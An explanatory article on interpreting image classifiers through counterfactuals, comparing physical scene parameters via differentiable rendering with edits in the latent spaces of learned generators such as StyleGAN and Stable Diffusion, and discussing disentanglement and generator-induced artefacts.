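# Explaining vision models with physical scene parameters or learned latent spaces, and the role of differentiable rendering

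## Vision models, scene parameters and latent codes

A vision model is a computer program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes an image as input and computes something about it, such as a label, a distance for every pixel, or a list of numbers for another program to use. To explain its behaviour, researchers often change the image and see how the output changes. For example, a classifier, a model that sorts images into categories, might label a picture of a dining room "folding chair" because of the shape of the chairs, their material, or the light in the room. To study a case like this, Beresna and Fiume (2026), in *Scene Parameter Saliency via Differentiable Light Transport*, computed a picture of a dining room from a digital description of its surfaces and lamps. They then traced the "folding chair" score of ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, back to the materials in the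 room. One wall was highly reflective chrome, so a surface that was not part of a chair could also have affected the score.

A pixel can be dark because the paint is dark, because the surface faces away from the lamp, or because something blocks the light, and its value may be the same in all three cases. A heat map over the pixels therefore shows where in the image the classifier is sensitive, but not which property of the scene it is sensitive to.

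### From pixels to a score

An image is a list of numbers. A common input size for ResNet-50 is 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 150,528 numbers. The network passes them through a sequence of layers, each of which computes new numbers, called activations, from the previous layer's. The term "activations" refers to a definite set of numbers only when the layer is named. ResNet-50's second-to-last layer has 2,048 activations, and in *MRD*, Beilharz and Wallis (2025) use these as the network's representation of an image. The last layer turns them into one score per category, called a logit, and the category with the highest logit becomes the label.

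Write $I$ for the image and $F(I)$ for one number that the model computes from it. $F$ can be the "folding chair" logit, a single activation, or the distance between the activations for two images. The gradient of $F$ is the list of its partial derivatives, one per input number:

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial I} = \left(\frac{\partial F}{\partial I_1}, \frac{\partial F}{\partial I_2}, \dots, \frac{\partial F}{\partial I_D}\right)$$

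Each entry is the rate at which $F$ changes when that input number alone goes up a little. For a small change $\delta$ to the whole image, the effects roughly add:

$$F(I+\delta) \approx F(I) + \sum_k \frac{\partial F}{\partial I_k}\,\delta_k$$

Neural networks consist of operations with known derivatives, so software can work backwards from the output through the layers and compute all 150,528 gradient entries in one pass. This is called reverse-mode differentiation, or backpropagation, and it takes about as much computation as running the network a few times.

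We can use the gradient to move every pixel in the direction that lowers the "folding chair" score. A person usually can't see the change, but the score can still fall a lot because the sum above has 150,528 terms. Suppose the gradient's entries have an average size of 0.01 (with pixel values running from 0 to 1) and every pixel moves by one grey level, 1/255, in that direction. The score then falls by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9, which can be enough to change the label. The result is an adversarial example, an input changed so that the model errs, often in a way people barely notice.

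What the experimenter wanted was a counterfactual explanation, a changed version of the input that alters the output and so shows what the output depended on. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) defines it as the smallest change to the feature values that brings the prediction to a chosen output. In practice researchers relax this into a sum of two penalties, which in its usual form is

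$$\min_{I'} \; \ell\big(F(I'), y'\big) + \lambda\, d(I, I')$$

where $y'$ is the desired output, $\ell$ measures how far the model still is from it, $d$ measures how far the new image has moved from the old one, and $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between them. An adversarial example often does well on both terms. It changes the label and stays close. As *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* points out, it fails on plausibility, a condition that the formula does not contain: the change exploits weaknesses of the model and alters nothing that a person would recognise as a feature of a chair.

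One remedy is to train the classifier to resist such attacks. According to the same paper, robust models give more coherent counterfactuals but are often much less accurate than standard ones. I think a more serious drawback for anyone explaining a model already in use is that a robust replacement is a different model, so an explanation of it may not hold for the original. The other remedy is to leave the classifier alone and restrict the changes. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) observes that a search over the entire input space often alters features that are only correlated with the label in the data. Searching in better coordinates than pixels might avoid this.

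### Two other sets of coordinates

One such set is the scene parameters $\theta$, the numbers that describe the physical scene behind the image, such as the position of each corner of the chair's surface, the roughness of the seat or the direction of a lamp. A renderer $R$ is a program that computes an image from these parameters. In *Differentiable Rendering*, Kato, Beker and colleagues (2020) sort a renderer's inputs into shape, camera, material and lighting, which are nearly the terms used in the dining-room question.

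A learned image generator offers an alternative to physical scene parameters. It is a neural network $G$, trained on a large collection of images, that turns a list of numbers $z$, the latent code, into a picture. The space of all such codes is its latent space. (Papers on vision models also use "latent" for a classifier's own activations, but here it refers to the generator.) For example, *SCE-LITE-HQ* (Zeid and Bender, 2026) searches the latent space of a general-purpose generator for small changes that alter a classifier's output, without retraining the generator for the task. *LeapFactual* (2025) argues that the search avoids adversarial artefacts because a good generator produces only images that resemble its training data.

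Both routes end in the same classifier:

$$\theta \;\xrightarrow{\;R\;}\; I \;\xrightarrow{\;F\;}\; F(R(\theta)) \qquad\qquad z \;\xrightarrow{\;G\;}\; I \;\xrightarrow{\;F\;}\; F(G(z))$$

The chain rule of calculus gives the gradient along each:

$$\frac{\partial F(R(\theta))}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial F}{\partial I}\,\frac{\partial R}{\partial \theta} \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial F(G(z))}{\partial z} = \frac{\partial F}{\partial I}\,\frac{\partial G}{\partial z}$$

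A two-pixel picture illustrates the rule. One pixel shows the seat of the chair, the other shows the wall, and a single lamp lights both. Turning the lamp up by one unit brightens the seat pixel by 0.8 and the wall pixel by 0.2; these two numbers are $\partial R/\partial\theta$. The classifier's score rises by 3 per unit of brightness at the seat and falls by 1 per unit at the wall; these are $\partial F/\partial I$. The score therefore changes by 3 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.2 = 2.2 per unit of lamp power. Beresna and Fiume interpret the size of such a number as the parameter's importance and its sign as the direction of the effect. The number is valid only for small changes around the current scene.

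Both routes use the pixel gradient from before, $\partial F/\partial I$. On the latent route, the software that computes this gradient can also compute the other factor, because $G$ is itself a neural network. The physical route needs $\partial R/\partial\theta$, the change of every pixel with every scene parameter. A conventional renderer returns only an image, while a differentiable renderer also supplies this derivative.

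One can estimate the derivatives without a differentiable renderer by changing each parameter slightly and rendering again. This is sensible for a few lamps, but a chair with 10,000 vertices has 30,000 position coordinates, and each needs its own extra render. Reverse-mode differentiation through the renderer computes all the derivatives in a single backward pass, without constructing the full matrix of pixel derivatives with respect to the parameters. Inverse rendering, which estimates scene parameters from one or more images, uses the same derivative, with $F$ as the mismatch between the rendered image and a photograph.

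### How a renderer computes an image

How to compute $\partial R/\partial\theta$ depends on how $R$ works. Rasterisation, the fast method behind most video games, starts from surfaces divided into triangles. It projects every triangle onto the pixel grid and, for each pixel, keeps the covering triangle nearest the camera. It then blends the properties at that triangle's three corners and uses a reflection formula to compute a colour from the blended material, the surface's orientation and the position of the lights. Kato and colleagues note that every step is differentiable except the choice of the nearest triangle, which jumps from one triangle to another at an outline.

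A basic rasteriser usually shades each point with direct light only, as if the rest of the room were not there. Ray tracing follows rays of light through the scene instead. The program sends a ray from the camera through a pixel, finds the first surface it meets, and works out how much light leaves that point towards the camera. That amount obeys the rendering equation, which James Kajiya and, independently, David Immel and colleagues introduced to computer graphics in 1986:

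$$L_o(\mathbf{x}, \omega_o) = L_e(\mathbf{x}, \omega_o) + \int_{\Omega} f_s(\mathbf{x}, \omega_i, \omega_o)\; L_i(\mathbf{x}, \omega_i)\; \cos\alpha_i \; d\omega_i$$

- $L_o(\mathbf{x}, \omega_o)$ is the radiance, roughly the brightness, that leaves the surface point $\mathbf{x}$ in the direction $\omega_o$, here towards the camera.
- $L_e$ is the light that the surface emits itself. It is zero unless the point lies on a lamp.
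- $L_i(\mathbf{x}, \omega_i)$ is the light that arrives at the point from the direction $\omega_i$.
- $f_s$ is the BRDF, the function that says how much of the light from $\omega_i$ the surface reflects towards $\omega_o$. Chrome and cloth differ here.
- $\cos\alpha_i$ is the cosine of the angle between the incoming light and the perpendicular to the surface. Light that comes in at a slant spreads over a larger area and so counts for less.
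- The integral adds up the contributions from all directions in the hemisphere $\Omega$ above the surface.

The textbook *Physically Based Rendering*, in its section "The Light Transport Equation", derives that equation from energy balance alone. The light leaving a surface must equal the light it emits plus the light it scatters. The derivation treats light as rays, ignores wave effects and assumes that the lighting has settled, so explanations based on physical scene parameters rely on simplified physics.

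The equation is hard to solve because of $L_i$. Light that arrives at the chair has left some other surface, where the same equation applies, so the light leaving each surface depends on the light leaving others. For example, a red object under a bright lamp tints its neighbours. Except in very simple cases, the equation has no analytic solution.

Physically Based Rendering works through one of those simple cases, the inside of a sphere whose surface glows evenly and reflects a fraction $\rho$ of the light that reaches it, equally in all directions. Substituting the equation into itself again and again gives

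$$L = L_e\,(1 + \rho + \rho^2 + \rho^3 + \dots) = \frac{L_e}{1-\rho}$$

The term $\rho$ represents light that has reflected once, and $\rho^2$ light that has reflected twice. With $\rho = 0.8$, about the reflectance of white wall paint, the total is $5L_e$. A program that stops after one reflection computes $1.8L_e$, or 36% of the total. A closed glowing sphere is an extreme case, but a good part of the light reaching the chair in a pale room has also reflected off other surfaces first.

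For ordinary scenes, programs estimate the integral by Monte Carlo sampling. They draw $n$ random directions $\omega_1, \dots, \omega_n$ with probability density $p$ and average:

$$L_o \approx L_e + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{f_s(\mathbf{x}, \omega_k, \omega_o)\, L_i(\mathbf{x}, \omega_k)\cos\alpha_k}{p(\omega_k)}$$

Dividing by $p$ corrects for sampling some directions more often than others. The average is then correct in expectation, provided the density is nonzero in every direction from which light contributes. To find $L_i$ for a sampled direction, the program follows the ray to the next surface and samples a new direction there. Path tracing is the form of ray tracing that samples whole light paths this way, over several bounces.

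The price is noise. The variance of an average of $n$ independent samples is the variance of one sample divided by $n$, and the typical error is the square root of that:

$$\text{error} \propto \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Noise falls with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many. A regular grid of directions would converge faster for a one-dimensional integral, but the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of dimensions (Physically Based Rendering, *Monte Carlo*). Each bounce adds two dimensions because a direction takes two numbers to specify, so six bounces at ten grid points per dimension would need $10^{12}$ evaluations for one pixel. Beresna and Fiume used 1,024 random paths per pixel for scenes with up to six bounces, which reduces the error to 1/32 of a single path's.

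A derivative of such an image is also an integral that the program must estimate from samples, so the estimate is noisy too. *Physically Based Rendering in the Latent Space* (2026) notes that moving the derivative inside the integral needs care wherever a scene parameter controls a sudden jump, such as the edge of a shadow.

### What has to be settled

Explaining a vision model with physical scene parameters takes more work than explaining it with learned latent codes. Better explanations would justify that work, so the first question is whether physical parameters help people understand a model better than latent codes do.

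There is a good argument for explaining vision models with scene parameters, because they have names and units and an experimenter can change one at a time. Beilharz and Wallis favor rendering for this reason, since it lets them test a model's sensitivity to shape while holding material and lighting constant. *Beyond Pixels*, a study of models of the visual area V4 in monkeys, likewise uses three-dimensional shapes because pixel-based methods make it hard to isolate a response to pose or lighting. Changing a latent coordinate may not isolate a single property in this way. *LeapFactual* explains that a generator trained without class labels mixes class features with everything else in the image in a single code, so changing the code tends to change both.

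One drawback of using physical scene parameters is that someone has to supply the scene. *Towards Scalable Multi-View Reconstruction of Geometry and Materials* (2023) describes hand-designed renderers as interpretable and able to show a scene under changed conditions, but limited in flexibility. A learned generator needs a lot of training data, but once trained it can vary properties that nobody has defined as parameters. Expressing an explanation in physical units also doesn't guarantee that it gives people insight. Experiments would have to test whether learning that a classifier's score depends on a wall's roughness helps people predict its next answer.

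The second question is whether a renderer can compute $\partial R/\partial\theta$ accurately enough, and with a practical amount of computation, for scenes realistic enough to be useful. Rasterisation is fast, but it omits most indirect light and is discontinuous at object outlines. Path tracing includes indirect light but needs many samples to render an image, even before any derivatives are computed.

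## Explaining a model through a learned latent space

A learned image generator avoids both of the renderer's difficulties: backpropagation supplies its derivatives, and its pictures contain shadows and indirect light because its training photographs did. An explanation made with a generator takes four steps:

1. Encode the photograph: find a latent code $z_0$ for which the generated picture $G(z_0)$ resembles it.
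2. Change the code until the model's output for the generated picture reaches a chosen value, with a penalty for moving far from $z_0$.
3. Decode the final code $z'$ into a picture.
4. Compare that picture with $G(z_0)$ and name what changed.

The second step usually minimises the earlier counterfactual formula, with codes in place of pixels:

$$\min_{z} \; \ell\big(F(G(z)),\, y'\big) + \lambda\, d(z, z_0), \qquad z_0 = E(I)$$

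Here $E$ is the encoding procedure. The term $d$ is again weighted by $\lambda$, but now measures how far the code has moved. For a classifier, the mismatch $\ell$ is usually the negative log probability of the desired class $y'$. For a model that outputs a number, it is often the squared difference from the desired value.

The choice of penalty strongly affects the result. Ha and Bender (2025), in *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors*, explained a model that estimates a person's age from a photograph of the face. With no penalty, the edits were drastic and some had no clear meaning. A penalty on pixel differences left both the picture and the estimated age almost unchanged. They chose to penalize the sum of the absolute differences between the two codes, with $\lambda = 10^{-5}$. They supported this choice with example pictures, so the best setting for another generator may differ.

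The difficulty of encoding a photograph depends on the generator. An autoencoder includes an encoder network that computes the code directly. A generative adversarial network (GAN), which is trained against a second network that distinguishes its pictures from real ones, usually has no encoder, so the user has to search for a matching code. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2025) encodes faces this way and shows three failures, in which the reconstruction altered the profile, the eyes or the hair. The model's score for the reconstruction can therefore differ from its score for the photograph. A fair comparison is between the reconstruction $G(z_0)$ and $G(z')$, since both contain the generator's errors.

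### Ranking a generator's coordinates

*Explaining in Style* (Lang et al., 2021) introduced StylEx, which uses a generator built for one specific classifier. The generator is a StyleGAN, a type of GAN whose first layers convert the latent code into several thousand style coordinates. Each coordinate controls the strength of one set of features in the layers that produce the image.

Lang and colleagues trained an encoder and the generator together and gave the generator the classifier's output as an extra input. They also penalised any difference between the classifier's outputs for a photograph and for its reconstruction. Without that penalty, the generator might leave out a detail the classifier depends on. For example, omitting a small diseased spot on a leaf adds little to the reconstruction error, but a classifier of plant diseases may depend entirely on that spot.

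StylEx then tests the style coordinates one at a time. Let $s_1, \dots, s_N$ be the style coordinates of $N$ images, and let $e_i$ be the vector that is 1 at coordinate $i$ and 0 elsewhere. The average effect of shifting coordinate $i$ by $\delta$ is

$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big[F\big(G(s_n + \delta e_i)\big) - F\big(G(s_n)\big)\Big]$$

The coordinates are ranked from largest effect to smallest, and a person names each one by comparing the pictures before and after its shift. For a classifier that separates cats from dogs, one coordinate might change the shape of the pupils and another might open the mouth. The ranking needs no gradients, but it does need many pictures. Shifting each of 5,000 coordinates in 100 images means generating and classifying 500,000 pictures.

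Each entry on StylEx's list shows how changing one coordinate affects the classifier's output, which is more informative than a single edited picture in which ten things have changed. But testing coordinates one at a time can miss a pair that affects the output only when both change together. Each new classifier also needs a new generator, which requires a large set of images and a long training run.

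### Steering a diffusion model

Later methods avoid this training by using an existing generator, usually a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step until a picture remains. Stable Diffusion, a widely used diffusion model, removes noise from a compressed code, guided by a text prompt at each step, and then decodes the code into pixels.

Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, steer Stable Diffusion with the gradient of whatever classifier they want to explain. To turn a photograph of one dog breed into another, their program goes through these steps:

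- A captioning model describes the photograph, for example "an image of a koala hanging on a tree".
- An inversion procedure finds the starting noise and other inputs from which Stable Diffusion reproduces the photograph.
- The program replaces the class name in the caption with the new class and generates a first edit. It reuses Stable Diffusion's internal maps of which word affects which part of the picture, so that the layout stays roughly the same.
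- A segmentation model marks the pixels that belong to the object.
- An optimiser adjusts the starting noise and the encoded text to raise the classifier's confidence in the new class.

With $z$ for the noise-free code at the end of the denoising, $D$ for the decoder and $E$ for the encoder, the optimiser maximises

$$\log p_F\big(y' \mid D(z)\big) - w_1\,\big\lVert (1-S_z)\odot(z - E(I))\big\rVert_2^2 - w_2\,\big\lVert (1-S_I)\odot(D(z) - I)\big\rVert_2^2$$

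The first term is the log-probability of the desired class. The other two measure how far the result has moved from the original, in the code and in pixels. The masks $S_z$ and $S_I$ are close to 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, so these two terms penalize only changes to the background. Penalizing changes to the whole picture would make it hard to turn a large white animal brown.

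The mask also determines what a counterfactual can reveal. If the mask protects the background, the counterfactual won't show that a classifier recognises a crab by the sand around it. Augustin and colleagues therefore run another type of test, in which they protect the object instead and raise or lower one activation in the classifier's second-to-last layer. For one photograph of a fiddler crab, lowering one such activation removed the sand but left the crab, and the classifier's confidence in "fiddler crab" fell from 0.93 to 0.04.

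Counterfactuals also revealed a mistake that would have been hard to guess. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, labels 14% of the "viaduct" photographs in a standard test set as "steel arch bridge". The counterfactuals that corrected this label changed the shape of the arch, which suggests that CLIP separates the two classes by shape and relies little on whether the bridge is steel.

Each explanation takes a lot of computation. It uses 20 optimisation steps of 20 denoising steps each, so the program runs 400 denoising steps and sends gradients back through them. The intermediate results don't fit in a graphics card's memory, so the program recomputes many of them when it calculates the gradients.

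### Simpler and cheaper searches

Counterfactual Attacks, the method of Goldwasser and Hooker, drops the distance penalty altogether. After encoding the image, it repeats one update,

$$z \leftarrow z + \eta\, \frac{\partial F(G(z))}{\partial z}$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, and stops as soon as the output reaches the target. (To lower the output, it subtracts the gradient instead.) If the search ends, the counterfactual has the desired score, which a method that trades the score against a distance can't guarantee. But the search may not end, so Goldwasser and Hooker suggest a limit on the number of steps.

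Only the starting point and early stopping keep the result close to the original, which may be enough when the target is near. Goldwasser and Hooker moved a classifier's probability to 0.75 or 0.25, just past the decision boundary. Ha and Bender, who needed a penalty, had a more distant target because they set a target age of 80 for faces labeled young in the data.

The first experiment used MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. The classifier was a small network with 97% accuracy, and the generator was an autoencoder with a 64-dimensional latent space. In one case, the classifier had misclassified a 6 as a 0, and the search lengthened the stroke at the top left until the classifier labeled the image a 6.

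The second used CelebA, a collection of over 200,000 photographs of celebrities with 40 yes-or-no labels each. Goldwasser and Hooker trained four small classifiers, one each for smiling, youth, attractiveness and gender, with test accuracies between 80% and 91%. The generator was a StyleGAN3 that produced images of 256 by 256 pixels. It started from weights that others had trained on faces, and training took three days on four A4000 graphics cards, or 288 card-hours.

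To measure what changed, they used a second set of models. For each labelled attribute $a$, such as lipstick or glasses, a model $g_a$ estimates whether the attribute is present. The attribute's score is

$$\phi_a = \frac{g_a(I') - g_a(I)}{\text{range of } a}$$

with $I'$ for the counterfactual and a range of 1 for yes-or-no attributes. If the estimate for lipstick falls from 0.9 to 0.2, its score is −0.7. Averaged over 100 counterfactuals, with signs adjusted for the direction of the change, these scores linked youth, attractiveness and femininity with makeup, lipstick and arched eyebrows.

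Goldwasser and Hooker didn't run a broad comparison with other methods, because they were aiming for ease of use. They also don't report the time per explanation or a success rate for the faces, so their results show that the method can work but not how often.

SCE-LITE-HQ, by Zeid and Bender, has more parts and more measurements. It uses Stable Diffusion 3 for photographs and PathLDM, a generator for microscope images, for tissue samples. At each denoising step $t$ it minimises

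$$\beta\,\ell\big(\hat F(D(\hat z_t)),\, y'\big) + \lambda_1 \lVert z_t - z_0\rVert_1 + \lambda_2 \lVert z_t - z_0\rVert_2$$

The first term pulls the picture towards the desired label with strength $\beta$. The other two keep the current code $z_t$ near the code of the original photograph. A mask keeps the edit local by restoring the original state of every region that has hardly changed.

The symbol $\hat z_t$ stands for a shortcut that makes the method fast. In the generator's training, a noisy code is a mixture of a clean code and noise $\varepsilon$, $z_t = (1-t)\,z_{\text{clean}} + t\,\varepsilon$, and the network learns to predict the velocity $v = \varepsilon - z_{\text{clean}}$. Subtracting $t$ times the velocity gives the clean code:

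$$z_t - t\,v = (1-t)\,z_{\text{clean}} + t\,\varepsilon - t\,\varepsilon + t\,z_{\text{clean}} = z_{\text{clean}}$$

The program can therefore estimate the finished picture from any step without running the remaining steps or sending gradients back through them. The estimate is only as accurate as the predicted velocity.

$\hat F$ is a smoothed copy of the classifier. Zeid and Bender train it to imitate the original, using adversarial training and smoother activation functions to make its gradient less noisy. The search uses this copy, so the user still has to confirm the result on the original classifier.

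Zeid and Bender tested the method on four ResNet-18 classifiers. Two recognise blond hair and smiling in CelebA, at 128 by 128 pixels. A third learned blond hair from a poisoned version of CelebA, in which most blond people were women and most dark-haired people were men. The fourth recognises tumours in Camelyon17, a set of microscope images of lymph nodes, after training on a subset in which malignant samples came from one hospital and benign ones from another.

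Their main measure of fidelity is the non-adversarial rate, the percentage of counterfactuals changing the original classifier's label that also change the label of a smoothed copy. The comparison includes four earlier diffusion methods (ACE, DIME, FastDIME and SCE). The last two columns show the computing resources used on one H100 graphics card, averaged over three runs with 40 images each.

| Method | Blond | Smiling | Blond, poisoned | Camelyon17 | Seconds per image | Peak GPU memory (GB) |
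|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 73.3 | 98.0 | 38.8 | 32.8 | 25.05 | 41.0 |
| DIME | 64.4 | 90.0 | 19.5 | 47.8 | 27.04 | 1.0 |
| FastDIME | 62.5 | 78.0 | 68.5 | 36.0 | 1.76 | 1.0 |
| SCE | 100.0 | 92.1 | 98.9 | 95.3 | 32.40 | 53.0 |
| SCE-LITE-HQ | 86.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 75.8 | 0.66 | 11.6 |

SCE-LITE-HQ is about 49 times faster than SCE, which needs a generator trained for each dataset. SCE-LITE-HQ also scores higher on fidelity in two of the four tasks. The times almost certainly don't include training the smoothed copy, since the whole run of 40 images took 26 seconds.

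The fidelity scores need some caution because the search follows a smoothed copy of the classifier, and a copy of the same type computes the scores. When Zeid and Bender used the original classifier's gradient instead, the score for blond hair fell from 86.7 to 44.4. Part of that drop probably reflects a real increase in adversarial edits, but part may come from the similarity between the copy used for the search and the one used for scoring.

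Counterfactuals can also be judged by how much they help repair the classifier, a measure that depends less on the copy. Fine-tuning with those from SCE-LITE-HQ removed 47.9% of the errors on Camelyon17, against 22.2% for SCE. On the poisoned hair data, DIME had by far the lowest fidelity score but removed 21.7% of the errors, about the same as SCE-LITE-HQ (21.6%), so the fidelity score is a poor guide to how useful a counterfactual is for repair.

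### What latent codes can reach

Explanations made with a learned latent space are often photorealistic, and nobody has to build a scene. In a survey by Augustin and colleagues, people rated 76.0% of the DiG-IN counterfactuals as realistic, against 40.4% for an earlier diffusion method. The same program worked on cars, birds, food and faces without retraining Stable Diffusion. Zeid and Bender show images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, but only as examples, without scores.

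A bigger advantage of a learned latent space is that it can represent attributes that have no physical parameter, such as age. As a face ages, its jaw shape, skin texture, lip thickness and amount of hair all change, so someone working with a renderer would need a model of how thousands of vertices and material values change together. Ha and Bender used a generator that others had already trained to produce one person at target ages of 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80 from a single photograph.

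They also compared this search with one that edits pixels and cleans up the result with a diffusion model. The pixel version mostly added wrinkles or smoothed the skin, and it changed an average of 2.68 of 40 facial attributes, while the latent version changed 3.61. But a second, separately trained age model had less disagreement with the first on the latent counterfactuals than on the pixel ones (an average of 0.184 against 0.260, on a scale from 0 to 1). Edits that work on two models are less likely to exploit a weakness of one, so the latent version's larger changes seem worthwhile.

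In one DiG-IN example with two similar dog breeds, replacing "Walker hound" with "redbone" in the caption produced a dog that the classifier scored 0.00 for redbone, and the optimisation raised this score to 0.99. To make this change, a renderer would need a separate model of each breed's body and coat. For the tissue samples in Camelyon17, it is hard to say what scene parameters would be suitable.

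This method works only for concepts the generator has learned. Stable Diffusion didn't connect the word "Clumber" with the spaniel of that name and generated a human instead. The optimisation restored the background but not the dog, and the classifier's confidence reached only 0.03. A user would be wrong to attribute this failure to the classifier, because it came from the generator.

### Naming what changed

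Someone has to name a latent coordinate after the experiment by looking at the edited images, whereas a scene parameter has a name from the start. Two people may describe the same edit differently, and both may miss a small change that affected the model more than the obvious one.

Goldwasser and Hooker's attribute scores partly address this by replacing one person's impression with numbers, which can summarise a hundred counterfactuals without anyone looking at each. However, someone has to choose the attributes first. Goldwasser and Hooker reduced CelebA's 40 labels to 26 by merging or dropping some, and none of the 26 describes hair length. One of their counterfactuals for the gender classifier clearly shortened the hair, but no score recorded this. "Wavy hair" appeared among the top attributes because it was the nearest label.

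A name can also be tested as a prediction. Ha and Bender found that their latent edits often added glasses to raise the age model's estimate for a young person. They then used a separate image editor to add glasses to people in other photographs and ran the age model again. The estimated age rose by seven years on average and by eleven in one case. This is much better evidence than the original edits because only the area around the eyes changed. The latent edits also added earrings between the ages of 20 and 40, but Ha and Bender didn't test earrings separately, so the evidence for them is weaker.

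### One coordinate, several properties

Naming the coordinates works best when each one changes a single property, which researchers call disentanglement. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello et al., 2019) proves that a generator trained on images alone is not guaranteed to learn such coordinates.

Suppose that the true factors behind the images are $z = (z_1, \dots, z_d)$, with at least two factors, and that they are statistically independent, so $p(z) = \prod_i p(z_i)$. Locatello and colleagues showed that there are infinitely many invertible functions $f$ with two properties:

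- $f(z)$ has exactly the same probability distribution as $z$.
- $\partial f_i / \partial z_j \neq 0$ almost everywhere for every $i$ and $j$, so each new coordinate depends on all the old ones.

Two factors are enough to see why. Let $z_1$ be the size of a chair and $z_2$ the brightness of a lamp, both independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Define

$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt 2}$$

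The new coordinates also have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is $(1 - 1)/2 = 0$. Because they are jointly normal, this makes them independent. A generator that uses $u$ can therefore produce the same pictures with the same frequencies as one that uses $z$, but increasing $u_1$ makes both the chair larger and the lamp brighter. Training data that consist only of pictures give no basis for choosing $z$ over $u$. For factors with other distributions, the proof converts each one to a normal distribution, rotates, and converts back.

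The result assumes that training uses no labels or other information about the factors, and that nothing about the network or the data favours one set of coordinates. Real networks do favour some. Goldwasser and Hooker cite work that found StyleGAN's style coordinates highly disentangled, and text prompts give Stable Diffusion a kind of label. A given generator may therefore keep its factors separate, but the theorem shows that we can't establish this from the images alone and have to check.

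Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets with known true factors. The random seed and the settings often mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way, without labels, to identify the models that separated the factors well.

Ha and Bender ran a small version of such a check. They made pictures of a red square on a grey background, trained a model to estimate how red the square was, and searched for counterfactuals in latent space and in pixel space. A perfect edit would change only the redness. The latent search changed the background by 0.032 on average, compared with 0.012 for the pixel search, and in one example it moved the square slightly. Some of this may be reconstruction error, but the effect for the user is the same, because something other than the named property changed.

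Labels don't fully solve the problem either. InterFaceGAN, an editing method that Goldwasser and Hooker adapted, fits a linear classifier to the codes of labelled faces. If $\beta$ is the vector of fitted weights, moving a code along $\beta$ raises the probability $p$ of the label. Because the classifier is linear, the distance needed to reach a probability $p'$ has an exact formula:

$$\eta = \frac{1}{\lVert\beta\rVert^2}\left(\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} - \log\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

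The direction for "young" mixed age with gender. When Goldwasser and Hooker moved faces along it, a woman's hair became shorter in one picture, and in another a man lost his facial hair and gained a hint of lipstick. These changes accurately explain the linear classifier itself, because it uses exactly that direction. But someone who used the direction to test whether another model responds to age might instead measure its response to lipstick.

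### Changes that come from the generator

Even with well-separated coordinates, part of what a counterfactual shows may come from the generator. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues make this argument about feature visualisation, the search for a picture that strongly activates a chosen part of a network. An unconstrained search produces noise. Adding a learned generator makes the pictures realistic, but they argue that it also makes it impossible to separate the network's contribution from the generator's.

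The chain rule shows how this carries over to counterfactuals. Let $g$ be the model's pixel gradient, written as a column, and let $J = \partial G/\partial z$. One step on the code is $\Delta z = \eta J^{\top} g$, and the picture changes by

$$\Delta I \approx J\,\Delta z = \eta\, J J^{\top} g$$

A step on the pixels would have been $\eta g$. The factor $J J^{\top}$ does not depend on the classifier. Suppose a face is described by two properties, lipstick and hair length. The classifier responds only to lipstick, so $g = (1, 0)^{\top}$, and the generator's single coordinate raises both properties by the same amount, so $J = (1, 1)^{\top}$. Then $J J^{\top} g = (1, 1)^{\top}$. The counterfactual has more lipstick and longer hair, and someone who looks at it will name both.

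In Goldwasser and Hooker's gender example, the hair may have been shortened because the classifier responds to hair length, or because the generator learned from celebrity photographs that men have short hair. Zeid and Bender report a similar case, in which counterfactuals for blond hair also changed eye colour at high resolution. They conclude that the classifier had learned the link between blond hair and blue eyes, but Stable Diffusion 3 may well have learned the same link.

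DiG-IN adds another source of change because its first edit comes from the caption alone. For one photograph of a polar bear, replacing the class name in the caption gave a confidence of 0.76 in "brown bear" before the classifier had influenced the image. Optimisation then raised this to 0.92. The resulting counterfactual mostly shows how Stable Diffusion depicts a brown bear.

Fel and colleagues propose an alternative, MACO, that uses no learned generator. It describes an image as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude and a phase. It fixes the magnitudes at their average over natural photographs and searches only over the phases, which matter more for recognising objects. The FID measures the statistical distance between the resulting images and real photographs, so lower is better. For one large network, it was 242 for MACO and 258 for the usual wave-based method. Both values are very far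 from photographic, so reducing the generator's influence makes the images much less realistic. Fel and colleagues left learned generators out of this comparison because a generator lowers the FID whatever the network under study has learned. For the same reason, a counterfactual's realism isn't evidence that the explanation is correct.

The objection is weaker for counterfactuals than for feature visualisation. A counterfactual starts from a photograph, and the user can run the classifier on the image before and after the edit. The change in score measures the classifier's response to the edit, however the edited image was made. The only doubt is which of the visible differences caused the change, and several checks can reduce that doubt.

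One way to see what the classifier contributes to the generated pictures is to keep the generator and change the classifier. Augustin and colleagues ran DiG-IN with four classifiers on the same photographs and got clearly different pictures. Since each photograph's caption and starting point were also the same, those differences come from the classifiers.

Another test is to look for real photographs that show the suspected property. DiG-IN had suggested that CLIP labels any spoon on a wooden table as "wooden spoon". Augustin and colleagues found photographs of such spoons in a large public collection, and CLIP gave two of them scores of 0.94 and 0.99 for "wooden spoon". This test needs no generator. Ha and Bender's glasses experiment comes close to avoiding one, but their image editor is also a learned generator, and it may have changed other details around the eyes besides the glasses.

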